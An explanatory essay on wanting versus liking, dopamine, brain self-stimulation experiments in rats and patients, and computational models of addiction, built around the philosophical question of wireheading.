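Until about 2000, nearly all the evidence came from animals. Since then, researchers have asked people directly. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors had often described patients as unable to feel pleasure. But according to Robinson and Berridge, patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about those treats and other rewards. The disease does most damage to the dopamine fibres that control movement, so these patients are a much less extreme case than the brain-damaged rats.

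Other researchers suppressed dopamine in volunteers, using drugs that block its receptors or diets that reduce its release. The volunteers rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but said they wanted less of it. Raising dopamine also affected wanting more than pleasure. Levodopa did not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. When amphetamine released dopamine in people's nucleus accumbens, the size of the surge predicted how much more of the drug they wanted, but poorly predicted how much they liked it.

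Some people have worked for drugs that they said they could not feel. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which Marian Fischman and her colleagues let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine too small to have a detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users reported no pleasure or arousal and said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Fischman recalled that they often insisted they had sampled both equally.

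A similar study found that opioid users would work for a very low dose of morphine that they mistook for a placebo, but not for an actual placebo. The researchers concluded that morphine's reinforcing effects did not seem to depend on euphoria or liking the drug.

The participants in both studies were experienced users, whose brains may react to tiny doses in ways that other people's do not. People also don't always report faint feelings accurately. Hedonism becomes hard to test if its defenders say that the cocaine caused pleasure too weak to report, and pleasure that a person cannot notice is a poor example of felt goodness.

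Researchers also disagree about how to describe the cocaine result. Robinson and Berridge treat it as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach cite the same work as evidence that "liking" can occur unconsciously. On both readings, something reinforced the users' choice without their feeling it. The button presses alone cannot show which reading is correct, because no one measured a hedonic reaction separately.

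In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that "liking" is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, though he warns readers that formal research takes a different view. If reinforcement means δ, a fully expected pleasure should feel like nothing, yet Marta's fiftieth bun still tastes good. The proposal is more plausible if reinforcement means r, the brain's evaluation of the sugar itself. The hotspot experiments fit this version because rats came to prefer places where they had received hotspot injections, so whatever increases "liking" can also reinforce behaviour. However, the unfelt doses are evidence against it, because they reinforced a choice without any feeling that anyone could report.

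### Evidence that the two belong together

Some evidence is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that dopamine affects wanting and never liking. In a 2019 study, Laura Ferreri and colleagues had volunteers listen to music in three sessions, after taking a placebo, the dopamine precursor levodopa, or the dopamine blocker risperidone. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both.

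One possible explanation is that music pleases people partly by raising expectations and then delaying or fulfilling them. Dopamine might intensify the anticipation, which then adds to the enjoyment. A drop of sugar on the tongue leaves little time for anticipation. If this is right, dopamine can contribute to some pleasures, even though pleasure can occur without it, as it seems to in the damaged rats. Taste may then be a poor model for the pleasures people care about most.

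Research on depression gives some support to distinguishing the brain's reinforcement signal from pleasure. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, the report of an expert meeting, links dopamine more closely to anticipation, motivation and learning than to enjoyment in the moment. It also notes that antidepressants that boost dopamine improve anhedonia only a little. If dopamine were a pleasure chemical and anhedonia were mainly a shortage of it, we would expect these drugs to help more, although drugs can fail for many reasons.

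The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts that wanting and liking can separate but thinks they seldom do. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that hunger normally makes us want food by making it more pleasant. In monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the taste or sight of food only when the animal is hungry. People who eat one food until they are full rate it as less and less pleasant, until the rating reaches zero or slightly below. If someone then unexpectedly offers them a different food, they find it pleasant and eat more of it. Pleasure and desire therefore fall together for the first food, and both remain for the second.

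Rolls says that exceptions often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system, or conditions such as addiction to cocaine. Most of the experiments described here fit this pattern, since they used toxins, mutations or drugs. The salt lever experiment fits less well, because the researchers altered the rats' need for salt and left their dopamine system alone, though the salt would still have tasted good to the rats if they had received it.

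In *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), Alexander describes milder exceptions from his own life. Eating one Pringle sharply increases his desire for the next without making Pringles taste any better. He also loved every moment of writing a novel but could not make himself write past the second chapter. These are anecdotes, though many people will recognise them.

Experimenters usually separate causes that work together in daily life by interfering artificially, so Rolls's argument does not show that dopamine and pleasure are the same. But it does limit what we can learn from the experiments about Marta on an ordinary morning, when she probably wants her bun partly because it will taste good. The separation between dopamine and pleasure hardly matters at breakfast, but it could matter a great deal to someone considering a brain electrode, which is also artificial interference.

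### From "wanting" to desire

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that pleasure drives everything people do. The cocaine users preferred one button even though they detected no pleasure from it. Hedonists can therefore no longer infer that pleasure motivated someone just because that person pursued something.

Muehlhauser draws the larger conclusion that neuroscience has confirmed that people desire more than pleasure. One commenter on his post objected that the findings do not show this. They may explain why people misjudge what will please them, or how dopamine can lead them to chase something that brings no pleasure, but pleasure could still be their objective. Another commenter gave the example of a child who wants to put a hand in the fire and then dislikes the result. The child's mistake shows, without any neuroscience, that people sometimes want what they will not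 enjoy.

The objection depends on the difference between what moves a person and what a desire is for. What a desire is for depends on what would satisfy it. A person may feel drawn to something without having it as a goal, like the smoker who hates cigarettes. The cocaine users who pressed the button had no idea that they were choosing cocaine, so it would be odd to say that cocaine, or a surge of dopamine, was one of their ultimate goals.

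The salt experiment comes closer to establishing Muehlhauser's conclusion but does not establish it. The rats could not have been pursuing a remembered pleasure, but they might have been pursuing one that their brains predicted, since salt tastes good to an animal that lacks it. The experiment refutes the hedonist claim that every desire grows out of past enjoyment of the same thing, but not the claim that desires aim at future enjoyment.

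Hedonists can make a similar mistake in the opposite direction. A third commenter argued that to want something is just to like the thought of it. Suppose a woman can save humanity by taking a drug that will make her forget having done so, cause her horrible pain for two minutes and then kill her. The commenter says she takes it because the thought of saving humanity pleases her, and concludes that everything people do is for pleasure or to reduce suffering.

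A reply in the same discussion explains what is wrong with this. A program could be built to choose whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips, and it could do so by feeling pleasure at the thought of each option and taking the most pleasant. Its aim would still be to make paperclips. The designer could instead have had it attach a colour to each option and pick the brightest, and nobody would then say that its aim was to see bright colours. In the same way, the woman's brain may select the act by the pleasure she feels at the thought of saving humanity, but what she wants is for humanity to survive.

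That reply was aimed at the hedonist, but it also applies to Muehlhauser, because dopamine is part of a mechanism too. Suppose the sight of the bakery sets off the same burst of dopamine in Marta whether she is buying a bun for herself or for her daughter. She may want the pleasure of eating it in the first case and her daughter's happiness in the second, so the burst doesn't show which she wants. To find out, one would have to ask what she would accept as a substitute. She might give up her own bun for something equally delicious, but refuse a pill that merely made her feel that her daughter had enjoyed one. The thought experiment about the electrode involves this kind of choice, so the neuroscience cannot replace it.

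The distinction neuroscientists draw between wanting and liking changes what an electrode might offer. In *What does pleasure want?*, Tooming (2022) disputes the assumption, often made by philosophers and psychologists, that a pleasant experience by its nature makes a person want it to continue, partly because it leaves no room for that distinction. He also describes "dynamic pleasure", which moves a person to explore other things instead of staying with the one that pleased them. If he is right, a patient could enjoy the current from an electrode in a hedonic hotspot without any urge to switch it on again. An electrode that stimulated only the dopamine system could produce the urge without the enjoyment. Alexander warns that someone might find a black-market surgeon and end up no happier, wanting only to keep the current running.

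## What happened when animals and people could stimulate their own reward circuits?

Since the 1950s, many laboratory animals and a few patients have been able to stimulate their own reward circuits by pressing a lever or button connected to implanted electrodes. Their behaviour is the closest evidence available on how people might act after trying wireheading. None of the electrodes could target "liking" or "wanting" alone, so what each patient said matters as much as how often they pressed the button.

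### Olds and Milner's discovery

In 1953 James Olds, at McGill University, was testing whether rats would seek or avoid electrical stimulation of the midbrain. In one rat the electrode missed its target. X-rays suggested that the tip was in or near the septal area, in the middle of the forebrain, but nobody verified this definitively (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*).

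Olds described what happened next in a 1956 article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, he gave its brain a mild shock, and it kept going back. The next day he could lead it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. Later he deprived the rat of food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with food in both arms. He stimulated its brain when it was halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, always stopped there and never reached the food.

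Olds then put a rat in a box where it could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever. After two to five minutes of learning, it pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current half an hour later, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Once the current was back on, giving the rat one shock got it pressing again.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported on 15 rats with electrodes in various places. They divided the sessions into half-minutes and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students, gives the results by site, including these:

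| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The famous result therefore rests mainly on four rats. A rat that pressed only twice a minute, at regular intervals, would have scored 100 per cent, so the percentages don't measure how fast the rats pressed. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, left the lever alone until the current was off, which suggests they disliked the stimulation.

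Pressing the lever produced only the current, so Olds and Milner concluded that the stimulation itself was rewarding. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* adds that the rats' response was comparable to their response to natural rewards. The title of Olds and Milner's paper uses the term "positive reinforcement", which describes behaviour rather than feeling, but readers soon concluded that the stimulation was also pleasurable. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, says the two men "brought pleasure into the brain".

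Olds saw support for hedonism in the results. The classical theory of the time held that drives such as hunger push an animal into action, and that a reward is only the reduction of a drive. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, argued that his rats contradicted this theory because they worked to increase the excitation of their brains. He also thought that separate brain areas for reward and punishment gave a physical basis to the hedonist's idea that pleasure attracts and pain repels. The experiments show that the stimulation attracted the rats, but they don't show that it felt pleasant.

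### How much rats gave up for the current

In an early survey, Olds placed 76 electrodes at scattered points in rats' midbrains and forebrains. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of these points and avoided the current at 11, and at the rest it had no motivational effect. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, stepping on it while looking out of the box, and five times an hour or fewer after that. With current, rats pressed about 200 times an hour when the electrode was at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times, or nearly two a second, in one part of the midbrain.

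Olds tested whether rats pressed this fast because they sought the current or because being in a small box made them press compulsively. Hungry rats ran a maze, eight for stimulation and seven for food, and by the end the stimulation group ran as fast as the food group. The stimulation group evidently remembered the current and went to get it, because even their first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation, got faster. It took them over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12.

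To measure how much pain a rat would endure for brain stimulation, Olds put a lever at each end of a box with an electrified grid between them. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid for three more at the other. Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for food. In some cases, Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as hunger. But a day without food is only a moderate test, so the result does not show that rats would give up everything for stimulation.

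Rats tested for an hour a day usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many days or months as Olds tested them. In a 48-hour session, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Electrodes in the forebrain gave a different result. One rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when the current was available all day. It seems to have had enough, so whether rats become sated depends on where the electrode is.

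### Did rats press until they starved?

The standard example of wireheading is a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its brain until it starves to death. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay that argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, describes a "frenzy of lever-pressing" that ends in death from starvation and self-neglect. The evidence usually cited is an experiment reported in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965).

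Their rats could get food only by pressing a bar during a limited period each day. When a second bar offered brain stimulation in the same period, some rats pressed it for so long that they did not eat enough to survive. They could not make up for the missed food later. The result is still remarkable, because a few minutes at the food bar would have kept a rat alive, and hunger should have made those minutes more and more attractive. But it does not show that a rat with constant access to food would starve. The rats that Olds tested for an hour a day over several months must have been eating between sessions.

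### What the current imitates

Olds found that hunger and testosterone changed how much rats pressed for stimulation, and that the effects differed between electrode sites. This would not be expected if the current triggered one general reward signal. One rat pressed three times as often for a weak current when hungry as when full. Another, which Olds had castrated and whose electrode was in the caudate nucleus, pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high but not for 55 when it was low. In 16 animals, hunger tended to increase pressing at sites where testosterone reduced it, and to reduce pressing at sites where testosterone increased it.

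Experiments on monkeys suggest why. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) had shown that monkeys could also learn from brain stimulation. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) found that neurons in the hypothalamus and a neighbouring area, like those in the orbitofrontal cortex, responded to food only when the monkeys were hungry. Monkeys also stimulated themselves in the same region, but did so less when full. Current at such a site seems to imitate food. In the terms used for Marta's bun, it raises r by an amount that depends on what the body needs.

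Other results suggest that the current produced something more like appetite than satisfaction. Rats ate more when Olds stimulated points in the side of the hypothalamus, whether or not they pressed for it. They usually pressed at extremely high rates for current at these same points. At a rewarding site in the forebrain, stimulation increased eating by almost half. If the current felt like a good meal, one would expect the rats to eat less. Olds suggested that the current might reach separate but neighbouring cells for hunger and reward, or that the urge to eat might itself be rewarding, as sexual arousal is. These results fit "wanting" well, but they do not rule out pleasure.

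Olds also tested chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic that later research showed blocks dopamine receptors. It completely stopped one rat with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus from pressing, but had very little effect on rats with electrodes further forward. Dopamine therefore seemed to matter more at some sites than at others, and the drug had not simply made rats unable to press.

### Which fibres carry the effect?

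Many of the best sites for self-stimulation lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of fibres that connects the forebrain with regions further back. Dopamine fibres run through it, so textbooks and newspapers came to explain self-stimulation by saying that the current excites these fibres. *Dopamine and Beyond* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes how researchers, including Peter Shizgal of Concordia University in Montreal, came to reject this explanation.

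Researchers inferred the properties of the reward fibres from the rats' behaviour. For example, they delivered the current in pairs of brief pulses. A nerve fibre needs a moment to recover after firing, so a second pulse that comes too soon adds nothing to the reward. The shortest gap at which the second pulse increases the reward shows how quickly the fibres recover. Such experiments pointed to fast fibres, insulated with myelin, that carry signals from the front of the brain towards the back. Dopamine fibres in rats are thin, slow and uninsulated, run the other way, and are hard to excite with brief pulses.

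But drugs that affect dopamine clearly alter self-stimulation, so many researchers adopted the "series-circuit" model, in which the fast fibres excite the dopamine neurons, which then produce the reward. Later experiments with light seemed to confirm it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons quickly learned to press a lever that triggered five seconds of laser stimulation, and control mice did not.

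The case against the series-circuit model comes from measuring how a rat's effort depends on both the strength of the stimulation and the work needed to get it. Simplified, the model behind these measurements is:

reward intensity = K × g(F)

F is the number of pulses per second. The function g is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. K sets the maximum reward. Suppose 50 pulses a second give half the maximum reward. A drug that amplifies the signal before it reaches the curve might let 40 pulses a second give the same reward as 50. A drug that acts after the curve raises K instead. The rat still needs 50 pulses a second to reach half the maximum, but the maximum is higher, and the rat will work longer for it.

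When rats received laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons, a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine both reduced the number of pulses they needed and increased the work they would do. The curve must therefore come at or after the output of the dopamine neurons. If the reward from electrical stimulation also passed through those neurons, it would be subject to the same curve, and drugs that act on dopamine should again change the number of pulses needed. But in 27 of 32 rats across four studies, those drugs changed only how much work the rats would do.

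Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that the reward signal travels by two routes, one through the fast fibres and one through the dopamine neurons, and that these routes join where the brain evaluates rewards and decides what to pursue. Their "convergence model" also explains the older finding that rats can learn simple movements to obtain the current despite extensive damage to the places where dopamine fibres end. The argument depends on the mathematical model used to interpret each drug effect being correct, and five of the 32 rats did not fit the pattern.

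If the convergence model is correct, a rat pressing a lever for electrical current is poor evidence that animals pursue the dopamine signal, because most of the reward may not depend on dopamine. The mice that pressed for laser light are better evidence because the laser acted directly on dopamine neurons, but they show only that the signal can reinforce pressing, which any theory of reinforcement would predict.

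In the 1990s, Shizgal and Kent Conover also let rats choose between sugar solution and stimulation. The rats chose sugar over weak stimulation, but chose stimulation when the current was strong enough. They also preferred stimulation with sugar to the same stimulation alone. Their brains evidently compared the two rewards on a common scale. The parent in Tomasik's example chooses in a similar way, refusing the machine at 20 and accepting it at 30.

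### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. His 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described two men who could stimulate different parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, favoured the button for the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came, and he sometimes pressed frantically to reach it. This sounds like pleasure mixed with a craving that the current could not satisfy. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing it, clearly to grasp the memory rather than for pleasure.

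Heath's best-known patient is known in the literature as B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old man who had been repeatedly hospitalized for chronic suicidal depression and turned out to have temporal lobe epilepsy. Heath used the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual. According to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy*, the researchers had him masturbate to a pornographic film while he received stimulation. They later hired a 21-year-old sex worker to have sex with him after a stimulation session, and Heath recorded the electrical activity of the patient's brain during orgasm.

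Heath's treatment of B-19 was abuse. He treated a suicidal man's homosexuality as a disease and staged sexual encounters for him as an experiment, while the man depended on him for care. Even if B-19 agreed, he was not free to refuse. His reports are also less reliable as evidence, because a patient under such pressure may say what his doctor hopes to hear.

B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" when he stimulated himself. He protested whenever the staff took the device away and pleaded to press the button a few more times. Moan and Heath also describe euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, which they say they observed as well as heard him report. His reports of pleasure are too plain to dismiss, but warmth and alertness are modest feelings to plead for, and asking for just a few more presses is typical of someone driven by "wanting". B-19 probably felt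 both pleasure and "wanting", but nobody took the separate measurements that could show which drove him.

All of this evidence comes through Heath, who had a treatment to promote. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts his claim that septal stimulation could make homicidal mania, suicide attempts, depressions or delusions go away, sometimes for a long time. Heath also maintained that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but the science writer John Horgan reports that a recent review of Heath's work casts doubt on this. Heath's general record is another reason to distrust him. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* says he tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades.

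### Patients with later implants

In *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They gave her a dial to control the current at home. The current also produced erotic sensations, and in time she was using it all day, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, but soon demanded it back.

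Her case is the closest in the medical literature to Niven's man in the armchair. The erotic sensations were pleasant, so pleasure probably first drew her to the dial. But when she asked her family to take the device away, she did not, at that moment, want the life it gave her. By then her behaviour looked mostly like craving. Her case is strong evidence that a person can lose control over a stimulator, but it does little to show that constant stimulation was her considered goal.

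A case from modern deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device delivers current continuously, was much less extreme. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik et al., 2012) discusses a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. His doctor tried different voltages and asked how he felt. The man grew happier as the voltage rose, until the feeling was so good that it overwhelmed him, and they settled on a more moderate level. The next day he asked for a somewhat higher setting so that he would feel a little happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused. The man described the feeling as pleasure and made his request calmly. He also turned down the strongest happiness available, which few pure hedonists would do unless being overwhelmed had begun to spoil it.

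Surgeons have since stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that rats work hardest to stimulate, in people whose depression had resisted other treatments. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that many of these patients improved quickly and stayed better. In some cases depression returned soon after the stimulation stopped and lifted again when it resumed. But prolonged randomised trials have not found clear differences between real and sham stimulation, so expectation may explain some of the improvement. The patients receive a constant current and do not press for each burst. Their doctors describe relief from depression rather than bliss, and Pallikaras and Shizgal mention a patient who initiated a pause in stimulation. Stimulating this tract therefore need not produce frenzy in people, at least at the settings that doctors choose.

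### Illness, contact and choice

*Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* states that only "depressed or deeply malaise-ridden" people stimulate themselves compulsively when given the chance. If true, this would reassure anyone worried that a healthy person would end up like the woman with the dial, but the essay gives no reference for it. B-19, who was suicidally depressed, fits the claim. Heath's patient with narcolepsy fits it less well, because he pressed frantically at times although he was not being treated for depression.

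The cases could hardly confirm the claim, because surgeons put electrodes only in people who are seriously ill, and almost anyone ill enough for brain surgery could count as "malaise-ridden". Support for the claim would have to come from healthy people who had the same electrodes and used them in moderation, and no such group exists. Healthy, well-fed rats press for stimulation thousands of times an hour.

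Illness also affects what a person gains from stimulation. Someone in constant pain who turns a dial may be seeking relief more than pleasure, and psychological hedonism counts both as ultimate goals. Marta, who is neither in pain nor depressed, would gain less relief and have more to lose. None of the patients faced the philosopher's bargain of giving up everyone they knew for a lifetime of stimulation, and B-19 pleaded only for a few more presses.

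A choice made after trying the current may not be better informed than one made before. Someone who begs for the current after trying it may have discovered how good it is, which people who refuse it beforehand can't know. But the current may instead have created a craving, and then the begging would not be a judgement about how good the current is. Rats show an effect of this second kind, called priming, in which recent stimulation makes them pursue more of it much more vigorously. Olds's first lever-pressing rat fell asleep soon after the current stopped, and started pressing again after one free shock.

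To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted some time after their last stimulation, when any priming had faded but they still remembered what the current was like. As far as the published accounts show, nobody asked B-19 this. The woman with the dial gave conflicting answers at different times. Doctors are also more likely to write up a patient who cannot stop than one who uses a stimulator sensibly, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often people lose control.

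## Does drug addiction show people pursuing the signal?

Few people have had a reward electrode, but millions have taken drugs that act on the same circuits. Cocaine keeps dopamine active for longer after neurons release it, and amphetamine makes them release more. Nicotine excites the dopamine neurons. Heroin suppresses the cells that normally restrain those neurons, and also acts on the opioid receptors involved in "liking". *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) treats addiction as a common human form of wireheading.

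This gives a defender of claim B a strong reply to people who refuse the electrode: they have never felt its effect and are judging it only from a description. People who have felt something like it sometimes give up their savings, their health and their children to feel it again. In 1890 William James quoted an alcoholic who said he would pass in front of a firing cannon to get at a keg of rum, though Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, note that James may have made the quotation up. In 2004 Montague, Hyman and Cohen wrote that the actions of dopamine neurons define the goals people should seek, and that these neurons are "hijacked by every addictive drug". If so, people may refuse the electrode only until they first feel its effect, and what they do afterwards shows what they already wanted.

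### An error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish's model explains how a drug could gain such a hold. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), assumed that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error and that a drug such as cocaine adds a surge of its own, D. With γ = 1, the error on taking the drug is:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, or D, whichever is larger

The words "whichever is larger" in Redish's rule mean that the error never falls below D, so the value estimate rises without limit as drug use continues. Suppose that r = 1, D = 0.5 and α = 0.5, and that no further reward follows the drug, so V(s′) = 0. Once the estimate has passed 1, the error stays at 0.5, and every further use raises the estimate by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the drug simply added D to the error, the estimate would level off at 1.5, the sum of the reward and the surge.

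| Number of uses | V for an ordinary reward | V if the drug only added D | V in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 25.63 |

Redish used a much smaller D of 0.025 in his simulations, so the simulated user at first takes the drug because it is rewarding and comes to overvalue it only over hundreds of uses. The user will still choose a large enough alternative reward over the drug, but that reward has to be larger the more often the user has taken the drug. A higher price also reduces drug use, though by less than it reduces the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought this might explain why giving cocaine users vouchers for abstaining is partly effective.

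He also thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine lose one per cent of its effect with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated user behaved in much the same way.

A drug that adds an uncancelled error is different from one that is merely very rewarding. Behzadan and colleagues set out to apply Redish's idea to programs that learn to play Snake, a computer game in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit. In one version, it gave six times as much reward as a seed but made the snake grow eight times as much, which makes a crash more likely. The programs ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored worse than programs that got no reward for the drug. But this drug only raised r, the reward, and Behzadan and colleagues say that better exploration could solve the problem,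 whereas in Redish's model more experience makes the mistake worse.

### How the predictions fared

The model predicts that a familiar drug will produce two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and another at the drug, and that every use will raise the drug's value. It also predicts that drugs will not show blocking, because some prediction error would always remain, allowing an animal to learn about a second cue.

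*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) acknowledges that the results are mixed. Researchers found both bursts, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In a 2010 experiment, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction. In 2007, Panlilio and colleagues found that rats showed blocking with cocaine, as they would with food.

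Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test because it prolongs the effect of dopamine but makes dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases their bursts of firing. They gave 134 rats either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For some rats, a light or tone predicted the reward for ten days, and then a second cue was added for four days. For the others, the first cue did not predict the reward, so they could learn to predict it from the second. The rats could then press one lever that switched on the second cue or another that did nothing.

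Among the rats that got food, those with a useful first cue made 59 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 69 per cent for the others. This difference is blocking. Among the rats that got nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so the first cue made no clear difference. This seems to fit Redish's prediction, but neither nicotine group made significantly more than half of its presses on that lever. These rats may have learned nothing about the second cue, in which case there was no learning to block.

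The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue provide better evidence. They made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, against 50 per cent among the least responsive rats. The food group showed no such pattern. Redish takes this to mean that blocking fails only in the minority of animals that overvalue the drug, which would fit the fact that most users never become addicted. The idea is attractive, but seven rats are too few to establish it. The working lever also stayed on the same side in both tests, so a rat that favoured that side would have scored high in both.

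Drugs may also distort learning in other ways. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, rats on cocaine or amphetamine learned less than usual from losses but as much as usual from wins. Such an animal would be slow to give up a bad option even without an error that never cancels. The review *Disordered gambling* objects more broadly that Redish's model seems to give drugs a unique power to addict, although people also become addicted to gambling. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) describes a model that avoids this problem. Its learner never updates its picture of how situations lead to the reward, so it keeps registering a positive error when the reward arrives, even without a drug.

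### From sensitisation to craving

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction by a change in how strongly the dopamine system reacts. Their theory, incentive sensitisation, dates from 1993 and works in four steps:

1. Repeated doses with gaps between them make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more strongly to the drug. This is sensitisation, the opposite of tolerance.
2. The change lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
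3. The brain associates the stronger reaction with whatever accompanied the drug, such as a syringe or a street corner, and these cues begin to set it off.
4. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the cues produce ever stronger urges, whether or not the drug still gives as much pleasure.

This explains why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and why craving comes and goes with the surroundings. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they cannot light a cigarette, but begin to feel it as landing approaches. Robinson and Berridge also cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation and Induces Habitual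 Control in Rats*, a cue for a reward made rats press a lever more only if they had earlier received cocaine.

A stranger experiment shows how far "wanting" can diverge from "liking". Experimenters used light to stimulate the amygdala, which can activate the "wanting" system, whenever rats encountered a rod that gave mild shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the stimulation accompanied sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when it accompanied cocaine, they did the reverse. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the stimulation made rats "want" whatever came with it. But rats that wanted only the stimulation would have made the same choices, so the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

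Doctors treating Parkinson's disease stimulate the dopamine system of people who were not looking for a high. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have addictions. Up to 45 per cent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome take much more levodopa than their doctors prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions, though patients with the syndrome do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do.

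The gamblers' behaviour is hard to reconcile with claim B. A patient's pill stimulates him whether or not he goes to the casino, so if he wanted more of the signal, he could take another pill. The drug seems instead to have made him want to gamble. But gambling also produces dopamine bursts, so he might conceivably be pursuing those. The patients who collect prescriptions look more like wireheads, but their behaviour also fits the theory that dopamine has made the medicine and its cues attractive.

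### How many users lose control?

Most people who try a powerful drug do not become addicted, though nearly all of them should if everyone's ultimate goal were the signal. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. The review *Smoking cessation among people with mental illness* gives a lower figure for heroin, 23 per cent of those who have ever used it, and reports 32 per cent for tobacco, 17 for cocaine, 15 for alcohol and 9 for cannabis.

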